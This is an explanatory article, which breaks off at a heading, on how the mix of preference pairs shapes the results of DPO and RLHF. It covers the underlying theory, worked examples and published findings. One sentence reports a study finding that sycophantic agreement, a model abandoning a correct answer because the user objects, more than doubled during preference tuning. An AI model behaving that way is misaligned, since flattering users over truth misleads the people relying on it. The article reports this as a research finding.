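# How the result of preference tuning depends on the preference data, and how far it can be predicted

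## How preference tuning works and what its data consist of

Preference tuning trains a language model on comparisons between responses. The model first learns to predict text from a very large body of documents, which leaves it fluent but unreliable at following instructions. Developers then usually train it to imitate example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Preference tuning usually comes after SFT. Its data consist of preference pairs, each containing a prompt and two responses, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Training on many thousands of these pairs raises the probability of the chosen responses relative to the rejected ones.

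The result of preference tuning depends on which preference pairs the model is trained on. Developers choose the prompts, the models that write the responses, and the people or programs that judge them, but they have often learned the effects of these choices only after training. Judging whether they could have predicted these effects requires some knowledge of what the training computes and what the data contain.

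### How developers make a pair

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, has published unusually complete accounts of how it trains its models. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes how the institute's team built preference pairs for the model family of the same name. For each prompt, the team picked four models at random from a pool and collected a response from each. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated every response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The response with the highest mean rating became the chosen one, and the team picked the rejected one at random from those with lower means. The team trained the smallest Tülu 3 model, which has 8 billion parameters (8B), on 271,409 such pairs. Developers used to rely on human raters for these judgments, and some still pay for human labels.

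### From labels to rewards

A label shows which response won and nothing about the margin. To get from wins to a score, most methods rely on the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a rater preferring y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / (exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes nothing.

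Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this assumption in two stages, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out before presenting their own alternative. The developer first trains a reward model, a network that scores single responses, by minimising −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over all the pairs. The language model itself then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts probability towards those with high scores. In this setting researchers call the language model a policy, meaning a rule that gives each response a probability for each prompt. The second stage maximises

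average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy).

The reference policy is the model as it was before preference tuning. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from it and equals zero when the two are identical. The number β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on text like its training text, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

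### Direct preference optimization

RLHF is expensive, because the policy has to keep generating text during training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model and the generation. Its starting point is that the RLHF objective has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r(x, y)/β) and then divides by a normalising term Z(x), a sum over every possible response. Nobody can compute that sum, but it turns out not to matter. Solving the equation for the reward gives

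r(x, y) = β log(policy(y | x) / reference(y | x)) + β log Z(x),

and since the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between rewards for the same prompt, the last term cancels. What remains is the implicit reward, β times the log ratio of the two probabilities. The DPO loss for one pair is

−log σ(implicit reward of chosen − implicit reward of rejected).

The equivalence with RLHF assumes that the policy can represent any set of probabilities, which real networks cannot do. In *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show that the number of preference pairs of each kind then partly determines which policy training produces.

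In an invented example, the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, the chosen response gives Canberra and the rejected one gives Sydney. Before tuning, the natural logarithm of the probability is −12 for the chosen response and −10 for the rejected one, so the model is about seven times as likely to write the wrong answer as the right one. β is 0.1. The table compares this starting point with two states that training might reach.

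| | Log probability, Canberra | Log probability, Sydney | Implicit rewards | Difference | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | −12 | −10 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Outcome A | −9 | −17 | 0.3 and −0.7 | 1.0 | 0.31 |
| Outcome B | −14 | −26 | −0.2 and −1.6 | 1.4 | 0.22 |

Before tuning, the policy and the reference are the same model, so both implicit rewards are zero, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the two answers. In outcome A, the right answer has gained probability and the wrong one has lost it. Outcome B has the lower loss, yet the Canberra answer is about seven times less likely than before tuning. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the implicit rewards, which widened because the probability of the Sydney answer fell by a larger factor. Since probabilities sum to one, the probability lost by both answers must have gone to responses outside the pair,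 and the pair doesn't determine which ones. Gopalan and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which chosen responses also lost probability in this way.

The size of each training step also depends on the model, because it is proportional to σ(implicit reward of rejected − implicit reward of chosen). This value is 0.50 at the start of the example and 0.27 in outcome A. A pair that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin has little effect, so the same dataset can change two models by different amounts.

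### The three parts of the data distribution

The data distribution is the mix of prompts, responses and labels in a preference dataset, including how often each kind of pair occurs. A pair that occurs a thousand times contributes a thousand identical terms to the loss. In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) split the process that generates the data into a distribution over prompts, one over responses to each prompt, and one over preferences between two responses.

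The prompts determine what the comparisons are about. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a later family of open models from the Allen Institute. It lists the sources of all 259,922 prompts in the preference data for the Instruct version, which is meant for ordinary chat. Roughly 28% of the prompts concern chat and precise instruction-following, 16% coding, 10% mathematics and 10% safety.

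Developers also choose which responses to compare. About half of the OLMo 3 pairs are delta learning data, in which a stronger model wrote every chosen response and a weaker model wrote every rejected one. The stronger model was Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, and the weaker was Qwen3-0.6B, which is about one-fiftieth the size. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that for most of the remaining pairs, GPT-4.1 picked the chosen and rejected responses from the output of 23 open models. It also reports that sycophantic agreement (giving up a correct answer because the user objects) more than doubled in the 7B model during preference tuning.

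Delta learning labels the larger model's response as chosen and the smaller model's as rejected, without a judge comparing the two. Any consistent difference between the models' responses, such as length, therefore also separates chosen from rejected responses. Ettinger and colleagues found that in a fifth of their unfiltered delta learning pairs, the chosen response was longer by about 564 tokens (word pieces) or more. They capped the difference at 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn data.

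Developers control the prompts in preference data, but this has not enabled them to predict the prompts' effects. When the OLMo 3 team increased the share of coding prompts, scores on coding benchmarks fell. Earlier, the Tülu 3 team wrote preference data aimed at mathematics and at coding, and neither set improved the skill it targeted. Changing the judge made little difference in one Tülu 3 test, in which five AI judges labelled the same 10,000 prompts and the resulting models averaged between 56.6 and 57.3 on the benchmarks. Kim and colleagues regard labels as the troublesome part, and their argument is a fair account of noise. They point out that developers control the prompts and responses, whereas raters are subjective and inconsistent, AI judges make errors, and collecting more data solves neither problem.

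### On-policy and off-policy data

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) defines on-policy data as pairs whose responses come from the model in training or a recent checkpoint of it. Off-policy data come from other models. Rafailov and colleagues designed DPO for pairs in which the reference policy generated both responses, but they expected developers to reuse public datasets, and many do. Researchers use the term "on-policy" loosely. Lambert and colleagues, for example, apply it to pairs in which their own model generated one of the two responses, and their base mix had 19,444 such pairs and 96,911 off-policy ones.

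On-policy data often help, but good results do not require them. Adding on-policy pairs raised average scores for Tülu 3. *CroCo* (2026), a study of multilingual tuning, repeated its whole procedure for EuroLLM-9B with responses from another model, aya-3B. The gains shrank to 1.7 points at most, and scores often stayed flat or fell slightly, whereas on-policy pairs had beaten the baseline in 10 of 14 settings. However, *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) warns that relying too heavily on on-policy data can make training unstable. OLMo 3's delta learning pairs are entirely off-policy, and they improved the reasoning version of the model even though plain imitation of the same chosen responses made it worse.

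Some developers now generate the pairs during training. The French company Mistral AI describes this online form of DPO in *Ministral 3* (2026). For each prompt, the current policy writes two responses, a reward model estimates the probability that each is the better one, and the loss weights the responses by those probabilities. A response that falls into an endless loop automatically counts as the worse one. There is therefore no finished dataset to inspect before training, only the prompts and the reward model.

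### Where preference tuning sits in current training

OLMo 3 Instruct is trained with SFT on about 2.15 million prompts, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, largely on tasks where a program can check the result, such as a mathematical answer or code that must pass tests. In the 7B version, DPO roughly doubled the score on AlpacaEval, an automated test of chat quality, from 21.8 to 43.3, and reinforcement learning then lowered it slightly to 40.9. The model's score on the MATH benchmark was 65.1 after SFT, 79.6 after DPO and 87.3 after reinforcement learning. Predicting the effect of the preference pairs therefore means predicting how an intermediate model will behave, and later training changes that model.

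Other disclosures from 2026 show that the order varies. Mistral's Ministral 3 chat models get SFT and then online DPO, while its reasoning models get SFT, then reinforcement learning, then online DPO. The Swiss open model Apertus 1.5 8B also gets DPO after reinforcement learning, and then a final alignment stage, according to *Represented but misread* (2026). *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a much smaller model that got one pass of DPO straight after distillation (training on a larger model's outputs), and then alternating SFT and reinforcement learning.

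Preference tuning remains in use, at least among developers who publish their methods. The models cited here are all open-weight and of modest size, and their reports do not show how the largest commercial laboratories use preference pairs. Lambert and colleagues noted in November 2024 that post-training data had not been released for any of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes.

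### What "predict in advance" can mean

The claim that nobody can predict the result of preference tuning can mean three different things, depending on how much information the forecaster has. It needs testing under each meaning.

Prediction from the dataset alone means reading the pairs, or computing statistics on them, and saying how a model will change. An inspector could find the length gap in the OLMo 3 data this way, but probably not the effect of the extra coding prompts, which the people who built the dataset called counter-intuitive.

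A forecaster who has the untuned model as well as the dataset can compute, without any tuning, the probability the model assigns to each response and how a first training step would change that probability. One reason to expect better predictions than from the dataset alone is that the reference policy, usually the untuned model, appears in every term of the DPO loss.

Prediction from small trial runs means tuning on part of the data, or tuning a smaller model, and extrapolating. The OLMo 3 team, for example, began with a near-uniform sample of 100,000 examples and trained on mixtures of 50,000 from that sample and 50,000 from a single domain. They used what they had learned to build nine candidate mixes by hand, then chose among them by their results. Whether this counts as prediction or as trial and error depends on how well the results of a small run carry over to the large one. The team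 developed its recipe on models of 7B or smaller and then applied it at 32B. Of the twenty benchmark scores that Ettinger and colleagues report for the Instruct models before and after DPO, sixteen moved in the same direction at both sizes. The exceptions included LiveCodeBench, a programming test, where the score fell from 20.0 to 18.8 at 7B but rose from 35.4 to 49.6 at 32B, and the average safety score, which barely changed at 7B but fell from 92.1 to 88.9 at 32B.

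## Theory: when the model cannot express the true reward

DPO and RLHF may not be equivalent in practice, because language models cannot represent every set of probabilities. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible responses of 100 tokens, and an 8B model has to compute all their probabilities from 8 billion parameters. Changing the probability of one response changes the probabilities of others, so the model cannot produce some combinations. Each policy corresponds to one implicit reward function, so the model cannot express some reward functions either. If the reward behind the raters' preferences is one of these, the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters can express that reward.

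When the model is misspecified, the mix of preference pairs can influence the result of tuning however many pairs the developer collects. Fitting a straight line to points on a curve is a familiar example of misspecification. More points make the slope more precise, but its value still depends on where along the curve the points lie. If the true relationship were a straight line, the location of the points would stop mattering once there were enough of them.

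Counting parameters shows that some rewards are unreachable, but not that any of them matter. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work on what happens when you sample from an ordinary language model, which writes one token at a time, and keep only the responses that pass some check. For certain models and quite simple checks, no model of this type can reproduce the resulting distribution. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) give a reason to expect such difficulties in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*. A reward model only has to score finished responses, whereas a policy has to choose each token with a probability that reflects the rewards of every possible continuation. They conclude that a policy is more prone to misspecification than a reward model of the same size. Neither paper measures how far any particular language model is from expressing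 its raters' reward.

### DPO as a weighted projection

Gopalan and colleagues analyse DPO under ideal conditions. They suppose that a true reward r* exists, that raters choose between responses exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts from r*, that sampling error is absent, and that training finds the lowest possible loss. Write n(x, y, y′) for the number of times the dataset compares responses y and y′ to prompt x. Among the implicit rewards r that the model can express, training then selects the one that minimises

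Σ n(x, y, y′) × d(p*(y beats y′) ‖ p_r(y beats y′)), summed over all pairs.

Here p* is the true chance that y wins, p_r is the chance implied by r, and d is the KL divergence between the two. The result holds because the average DPO loss on a pair equals d plus a term that measures how unpredictable the raters' choice is, and training cannot change that term.

Geometrically, DPO projects the true reward r* onto the set of rewards that the model can express. If r* is in that set, choosing it makes every divergence zero, and how often each pair occurs makes no difference as long as the comparisons link all the responses. Otherwise, some divergences stay above zero, and training trades them off against each other, giving a pair that occurs ten times as often ten times the weight.

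The reward that best fits the comparisons may not give the best available policy. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) makes the same distinction for a method that does not require specifying how reward differences translate into preferences. Its guarantees assume that the policy class contains the optimal policy. Without that assumption, a good fit to preferences implies closeness to the optimal policy only under further conditions, and the paper does not give a full theory for this case.

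### An example with three responses

Gopalan and colleagues construct a small case in which the counts determine whether DPO improves the policy or damages it. There is one prompt with three possible responses, whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. Response 2 is the best and response 3 the worst. The policy has a single parameter θ, and its probabilities are proportional to

(e^θ, e^−θ, 1).

Training starts at θ = 0, where each response has a probability of one third. Raising θ makes response 1 more likely and response 2 less likely, so training should lower θ.

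With t = βθ, the implicit rewards are t, −t and 0, apart from a constant that cancels. The true rewards do not fit this pattern, and each kind of comparison has a different best value of t.

| Comparison | True difference in reward | Difference the model can express | Best t for this comparison alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 against 2 | −1 | 2t | −0.5 |
| 1 against 3 | 1 | t | 1 |
| 2 against 3 | 2 | −t | −2 |

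Only comparisons of response 1 with response 3 favour a positive t. Their labels are correct, since response 1 is better than response 3. But this model can raise response 1 relative to response 3 only by also lowering response 2.

Let n12, n13 and n23 be the numbers of comparisons of each kind. Setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives the condition for the minimum:

2·n12·[σ(2t) − σ(−1)] + n13·[σ(t) − σ(1)] + n23·[σ(2) − σ(−t)] = 0.

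Each bracket is the gap between a win rate that the model implies and the true one. The factor of 2 appears because the difference between responses 1 and 2 changes twice as fast as t. The left side always increases with t, so there is one solution, and its sign follows from the value of the left side at t = 0. Since σ(−1) = 0.269, σ(1) = 0.731 and σ(2) = 0.881, that value is

0.462·n12 − 0.231·n13 + 0.381·n23.

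If it is negative, the solution lies at a positive t. Dividing by 0.231 gives the condition

n13 > 2·n12 + 1.65·n23.

Any positive θ makes response 1 the most likely and response 2, the best one, the least likely. It also lowers the average reward, which is (e^θ + 2e^−θ) / (1 + e^θ + e^−θ). This equals 1 at the start, where θ = 0, and is below 1 exactly when e^−θ < 1, which means θ is positive.

With ten comparisons of 1 with 2 and ten of 2 with 3, the threshold is 20 + 16.5 = 36.5. The sign of θ therefore changes between 36 and 37 comparisons of 1 with 3. The table gives solutions for β = 1, the value that the published figures imply. Gopalan and colleagues report the cases in the top and bottom rows, and solving the equation reproduces their values of θ.

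| n12 | n13 | n23 | θ | Probabilities of responses 1, 2 and 3 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | −0.43 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 1.17 |
| 10 | 36 | 10 | −0.005 | 0.332, 0.335, 0.333 | 1.002 |
| 10 | 37 | 10 | 0.006 | 0.335, 0.331, 0.333 | 0.998 |
| 5 | 50 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.47, 0.21, 0.32 | 0.90 |

θ depends only on the ratios between the comparison counts. A dataset with 5 million, 50 million and 5 million comparisons would give the same θ as the bottom row, so collecting more data in the same proportions would not help.

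Equal counts can also lower the average reward. Suppose the same model starts at θ = 2, where responses 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities of 87%, 1.6% and 12%. With equal counts and β = 1, DPO again lowers θ by 0.43. The probability of response 2, the best, rises to 3.4%, but that of response 3, the worst, rises to 17%, and the average reward falls from 0.90 to 0.87. Whether a set of counts lowers the average reward therefore depends on the starting model as well as on the rewards.

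### Sensitivity and predictability in the example

According to the summary of Gopalan's talk *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator* (2025), such failures are hard to anticipate because they depend on the preference data. The result in the example does depend on the data, but it changes smoothly with the counts, so the example doesn't show that failures are hard to anticipate. When the count goes from 36 to 37 comparisons, the ranking of the responses reverses, but no probability changes by more than half a percentage point.

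A forecaster who had the data and the formula for the policy could also predict the outcome without training anything. They could calculate the true differences in reward from the win rates in the data. For example, response 1 beats response 2 in 27% of comparisons, which corresponds to a difference of −1. They could then solve the equation for θ and use it to calculate the average reward. They would need the formula as well as the data, because the same pairs would do no harm to a policy that could set all three probabilities freely.

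The calculation is much harder for a language model. Nobody has a simple description of the rewards that a large network can express, and finding the exact best fit amounts to training the network. The data also cover a tiny share of possible responses, so win rates are not enough to determine the whole reward. The theorem does not rule out a forecast, but these obstacles mean that it would either require a lot of compute or be approximate.

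### Why accurate RLHF avoids the failure

In the three-response example, a reward model that can give each response any score learns rewards of 1, 2 and 0 (up to a constant) from any of the four sets of counts. The second stage of RLHF then finds the θ that best trades these rewards off against the KL penalty, without using the counts. With β = 1, the best θ is about −1.0. At this θ, response 2 has a probability of 66% and the average reward across responses is 1.42.

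This second stage cannot reduce the average reward. The KL divergence is zero at the starting policy, so the objective there equals the starting average reward. The best policy scores at least as high on the objective, even after the KL penalty is subtracted, so its average reward cannot be lower.

The argument requires that the reward model can express the true reward and has enough data to learn it, and that the optimiser then finds the best policy. In the example, RLHF's advantage disappears entirely if the reward model can only express rewards of the form (t, −t, 0). It then fits the same comparisons with the same weights as DPO and arrives at the same t. The second stage sets θ to t/β, which is the DPO policy. With 5, 50 and 5 comparisons, RLHF would therefore also favour the wrong response.

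Even accurate RLHF only ensures that the average reward does not fall, and it can still favour the wrong response. When the model starts at θ = 2 with β = 1, accurate RLHF raises θ to about 2.66. The average reward rises from 0.90 to 0.94, but the probability of the best response falls from 1.6% to about 0.5%. This happens because moving from response 3 to response 1 raises the reward with little penalty, while reaching response 2 would require a large, heavily penalised change.

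### The proposed repair

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds extra variables to the DPO loss so that the model's probabilities alone no longer have to fit every preference. The method relies on an approximation for large β, where the penalty keeps the policy close to the reference policy. Small changes in the parameters then have a nearly linear effect on the average reward. RLHF produces the same policy from any two reward functions with the same linear effect, even if they rank many responses differently.

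In the example, a small increase in θ from zero moves probability from response 2 to response 1 and leaves response 3 almost unchanged. Only the difference between the rewards of responses 1 and 2 matters for such a step. Adding the same amount to both has no effect on it. The true reward therefore splits into two parts:

(1, 2, 0) = (−0.5, 0.5, 0) + (1.5, 1.5, 0).

The policy can express the left part with t = −0.5. The right part is irrelevant to a small step, and AuxDPO assigns it to the auxiliary variables δ. Together they match all three comparisons exactly, so no trade-off remains and the counts don't affect the result. Gopalan and colleagues report θ = −0.50 and an average reward of 1.20 both with equal counts and with counts of 5, 50 and 5. IPO and DPOP, two other variants of DPO, gave θ = 0.10 with the unequal counts, so they also lowered the average reward.

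Without a restriction on δ, the auxiliary variables could account for all the labels and leave the policy unchanged. AuxDPO therefore requires

Σ ρ(x) × π_ref(y | x) × δ(x, y) × ∇ log π_ref(y | x) = 0, summed over all prompts and responses,

where ρ(x) is the probability of the prompt, π_ref is the reference policy, and the gradient ∇ describes how its log probability changes with each parameter. Vectors δ that satisfy the equation form what mathematicians call a null space. These are the changes in reward that would not alter the first step of RLHF. In practice the method has two auxiliary variables per preference pair, one for each response. It estimates the sum from the training data and, for large models, adds a penalty when the sum for a batch differs from zero.

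Gopalan and colleagues tested the method on two Llama models and one Qwen model. In one set of tests, they trained on UltraFeedback, a large public preference dataset, and evaluated on RewardBench 2 and MMLU-Pro. RewardBench 2 contains pairs of better and worse responses. MMLU-Pro contains multiple-choice questions, which they turned into pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. The table gives the percentage change, relative to the untuned model, in how often the model scores the better response higher.

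| Model | RewardBench 2, DPO | RewardBench 2, AuxDPO | MMLU-Pro, DPO | MMLU-Pro, AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3 | 32.4 | 8.2 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 14.1 | 43.3 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | −8.2 | 18.4 | 11.3 | 22.2 |

AuxDPO also beat DPO in all six tests where training and evaluation used different parts of the same benchmark, though by smaller margins. IPO did better than AuxDPO in one case, the 1B Llama model on MMLU-Pro after training on UltraFeedback. When the 8B model wrote its own answers to MMLU-Pro questions, its accuracy was 25.4% before tuning, 27.1% after DPO on UltraFeedback and 39.3% after AuxDPO. DPO lowered its accuracy in several subjects, including history, where it fell from 38.1% to 32.6%. AuxDPO reserved more memory than DPO, about 81 GiB compared with 26 GiB on most of the GPUs used for the 8B model.

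*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that converges on the right answer if either the model of how raters choose or the reference policy is correct. The method is relevant when the Bradley–Terry assumption fails, for example because raters disagree. The error in the three-response example is different, because the assumption holds exactly there.

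### How much of the argument applies to language models

The projection theorem is general, but the damage in the example comes from a very restricted policy. The policy has one parameter, while three probabilities that sum to one can vary in two independent ways. Adding a suitable second parameter would remove the misspecification, and the counts would then have no influence. A language model has billions of parameters but vastly more possible responses, so its misspecification could be severe for some rewards and negligible for others, and the theorem gives no estimate of how severe.

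Real datasets also lack the repeated comparisons in the example. The Tülu 3 procedure yields one pair per prompt, so nearly every count is 1 or 0. To apply the result, one has to group similar pairs, such as all pairs in which a longer answer beats a shorter one. Such grouping is plausible because training on one of these pairs changes the model's behaviour on others, but the theorem gives no rule for which pairs belong together.

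The analyses of RLHF and of the repair rely on the large-β approximation. The analysis of DPO in the example doesn't need it, because the implicit rewards are exactly t, −t and 0 for every β. At β = 1, AuxDPO reaches an average reward of 1.20 and exact RLHF reaches 1.42, because AuxDPO stops at θ = −0.50, about halfway to the RLHF solution. At β = 10, the two values of θ are close, −0.050 for AuxDPO and −0.053 for RLHF. Gopalan and colleagues prove that the error can be made arbitrarily small by making β large enough, but they don't establish how large β must be for a language model.

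The constraint on δ may also be too strict to be useful if it is enforced exactly. The 8B model has about 8 billion trainable parameters, while the UltraFeedback data contain about 340,000 pairs and so require about 680,000 auxiliary variables, one for each response. If the gradients for these responses are linearly independent, which is possible with so many more parameters than responses, only δ = 0 satisfies the constraint exactly on the training data, and AuxDPO reduces to DPO. The implementation avoids this by enforcing the constraint loosely and keeping δ away from zero. AuxDPO's gains are real, but they may come partly from another effect, such as letting the model leave awkward pairs unfitted.

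The experiments offer some evidence that misspecification is involved. Gopalan and colleagues varied how much of the model was trainable, and found that AuxDPO did significantly better than DPO when training could change only the last layer or a small add-on to it. This fits the theory, because a more restricted model should suffer more from misspecification. However, none of their language-model experiments held the responses and labels fixed while changing how often each kind of pair occurred. They therefore tested AuxDPO, but showed the sensitivity to pair counts that motivated it only in the three-response example.

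### When RLHF and DPO give different results

Shi and colleagues compare the two methods more systematically, also assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation. They judge a policy by its average true reward minus the KL penalty. The result depends on what each model can express.

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can express the best policy | Equal | DPO at least as good |
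| Policy cannot express the best policy | RLHF at least as good | Either can win |

The bottom-left cell is the case in which Gopalan and colleagues compare DPO with accurate RLHF. Shi and colleagues illustrate it with essentially the same one-parameter policy, but with two equally good responses and a bad one between them. Comparisons of one good response with the bad one push θ in one direction, and comparisons of the other good response with the bad one push it in the opposite direction. If there are equally many of each, they cancel, and DPO leaves the policy uniform however bad the bad response is. RLHF with a small β moves the policy towards one of the good responses and makes the bad one rare. If the restriction applies to the reward model instead of the policy, the reward model gives all three responses the same reward, so RLHF leaves the policy unchanged, while DPO finds the best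 policy.

When the reward model and the policy are limited in exactly the same way, RLHF and DPO perform equally well, and online DPO can outperform both. Sampling new pairs during training changes the projection's weights and can concentrate them on responses the current policy produces. But if the reward model is accurate and only the policy is limited, RLHF can still outperform online DPO, even with a sampling method designed to bring DPO closer to the RLHF objective.

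Shi and colleagues tested these predictions with GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model, on a public safety dataset. A separate reward model supplied the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the learned reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better than online DPO with a weak policy and an accurate reward model, and worse with a strong policy and a weak reward model. RLHF also did worse when both were weakened, which they attribute to an especially weak reward model. These experiments support the table because they varied what the models could express, but they did not vary the mix of pairs.

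When data is limited, reward-model training and DPO can perform differently even if neither model is misspecified. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses whose reward depends on only k of d features. The reward model's squared error shrinks roughly as k·log(d)/n, where n is the number of pairs, if the estimator limits how many features the model uses. DPO's error shrinks only as d/n, because the policy has to learn a mixture of the reward and the reference policy's probabilities, which generally involves all d features. Ordinary reward-model training doesn't limit the number of features. Even so, reward models trained this way in their GPT-2 experiments, with between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs, learned the preferences better than DPO as the data became scarcer.

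Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, locate the problem in the reference policy. They show that the RLHF-optimal policy favours the better response in a pair only if

log π_ref(better) − log π_ref(worse) > −(difference in true reward) / β.

In the earlier example about Australia's capital, the left side was −2 and β was 0.1. The optimal policy would prefer Canberra to Sydney only if the reward difference exceeded 0.2, which corresponds to raters choosing Canberra more than 55% of the time. With β = 1, they would have to choose it more than 88% of the time. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF have different objectives whenever the condition fails, and they add constraints to the training objective to prevent this.

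If the policy is unrestricted and the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, the DPO loss has its minimum at the RLHF-optimal policy whether or not the condition holds, so that conclusion is too strong. When the condition fails, both methods produce a policy that makes Sydney the more likely response. The condition is still useful for forecasting, because its left side depends only on the untuned model and shows which pairs need a large difference in reward to change which response is more likely.

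The data can also shape the reward when the policy has no limits at all. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* considers chosen and rejected responses drawn independently from two distributions and shows that an unrestricted DPO policy is then proportional to

reference probability × (probability among chosen / probability among rejected)^(1/β).

The paper infers that DPO and RLHF may reach very different policies. But under its assumption of independence, the labels follow a Bradley–Terry model in which a response's reward is the logarithm of its probability under the chosen distribution divided by its probability under the rejected one. An unrestricted reward model would learn this same reward, and RLHF would give the same policy as DPO. The formula is more informative about delta learning data, where a stronger teacher writes the chosen responses and a weaker teacher writes the rejected ones.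 Before any filtering, if the stronger teacher is ten times as likely as the weaker one to write a response, that response has a reward of log 10, or about 2.3, whether the difference comes from accuracy, length or style. An unrestricted student would adopt all of these differences in proportion, while a real student adopts the version that its parameters can best express.

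## Theory: when raters disagree

When raters disagree, the mix of preference pairs can affect the result of tuning even if the policy can represent any set of probabilities. The analysis so far assumed that all labels follow a Bradley–Terry model with a single reward. In practice, some raters prefer short answers and others prefer long ones, and most datasets do not record who gave which label. Pooled labels from raters with different rewards generally do not fit any single Bradley–Terry model. Training then has to compromise between comparisons, much as it does when the model's capacity is limited, and the compromise depends on which responses the developer sampled.

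### The Borda count

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, divide raters into types, each with its own reward and its own Bradley–Terry model. They show that DPO on pooled, anonymous labels ranks responses by their Borda count, a score from voting theory. In an election, a candidate's Borda count is the number of rivals that voters rank below it, added up over all the ballots. For preference data, the equivalent is the chance that a response beats a randomly drawn alternative:

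B(y) = Σ D(y′) × P(y beats y′), summed over responses y′.

Here D(y′) is the probability of drawing y′ when the developer samples responses to the prompt, and P is the win rate with a randomly chosen rater.

The proof is short. Write s(y) for the implicit reward of response y. At the minimum of the expected DPO loss, the derivative with respect to each s(y) is zero, which gives

Σ D(y′) × σ(s(y) − s(y′)) = B(y).

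The left side is the same increasing function of s(y) for every response, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher implicit reward. The same argument applies to a reward model that can give each response any score.

The result requires unlimited data, an unrestricted policy, and pairs whose two responses come independently from D. The loss must also have a minimum, which it lacks if some group of responses wins every comparison with the rest. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) found that 1,320 of the 1,399 sets of preferences in CoVal, an OpenAI dataset, do not have this problem.

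The Borda count determines the order of the implicit rewards, not of the probabilities, so the response with the highest count can still be less likely than one the reference policy strongly favoured. If all raters share one reward, the Borda order matches the order of that reward whatever D is. If they disagree, the order can depend on which alternatives the developer sampled, and collecting more pairs from the same D doesn't remove this dependence.

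### An example where sampling decides the winner

Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of rater and three responses.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average reward | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Response 2 has the highest average reward. When comparisons are pooled, response 1 beats response 2 in 49.8% of them, response 2 beats response 3 in 52.0%, and response 1 beats response 3 in 57.5%. No single Bradley–Terry model fits all three rates, because the first two would imply that response 1 beats response 3 in 51.8% of comparisons rather than 57.5%.

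Suppose that response 3 makes up a share q of the sampled responses and that the other two split the rest equally. The difference in Borda counts is then

B(1) − B(2) = −0.0021 × (1 − q) + 0.0545 × q,

which is zero at q ≈ 3.7%. Response 2 wins below that share and response 1 wins above it. The table also gives the probabilities that DPO would produce with β = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives each response one third.

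| Share of response 3 | B(1) | B(2) | DPO probabilities of responses 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5005 | 0.5014 | 46%, 47%, 7% |
| 4% | 0.5020 | 0.5018 | 47%, 46%, 7% |
| 33% | 0.524 | 0.507 | 62%, 32%, 7% |

Raising the share from 2% to 4% reverses the ranking but moves each probability by about one percentage point. Raising it to a third has a much larger effect. The main problem in this example, though, is not sampling but that the labels barely reflect how strongly each type prefers its favourite. Type A prefers response 1 to response 2 by 5 points and type B prefers response 2 by 6, but both types choose their favourite almost every time, so the labels nearly cancel. With the same β and reference policy, the best policy for the average reward would give response 2 a probability of 99%, while DPO gives it less than 50% in every row.

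The winner also depends on how consistently raters choose. With equal sampling, response 1 wins, but if the raters' choices are noisier (their rewards count half as much in the Bradley–Terry formula), response 2 wins. The average rewards are the same in both cases.

As *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes, voting theorists have long known that the Borda count can fail to elect a candidate who beats every other candidate head to head. Response 2 is such a candidate here, because it beats response 1 narrowly and response 3 by a wider margin.

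### How often sampling matters in survey data

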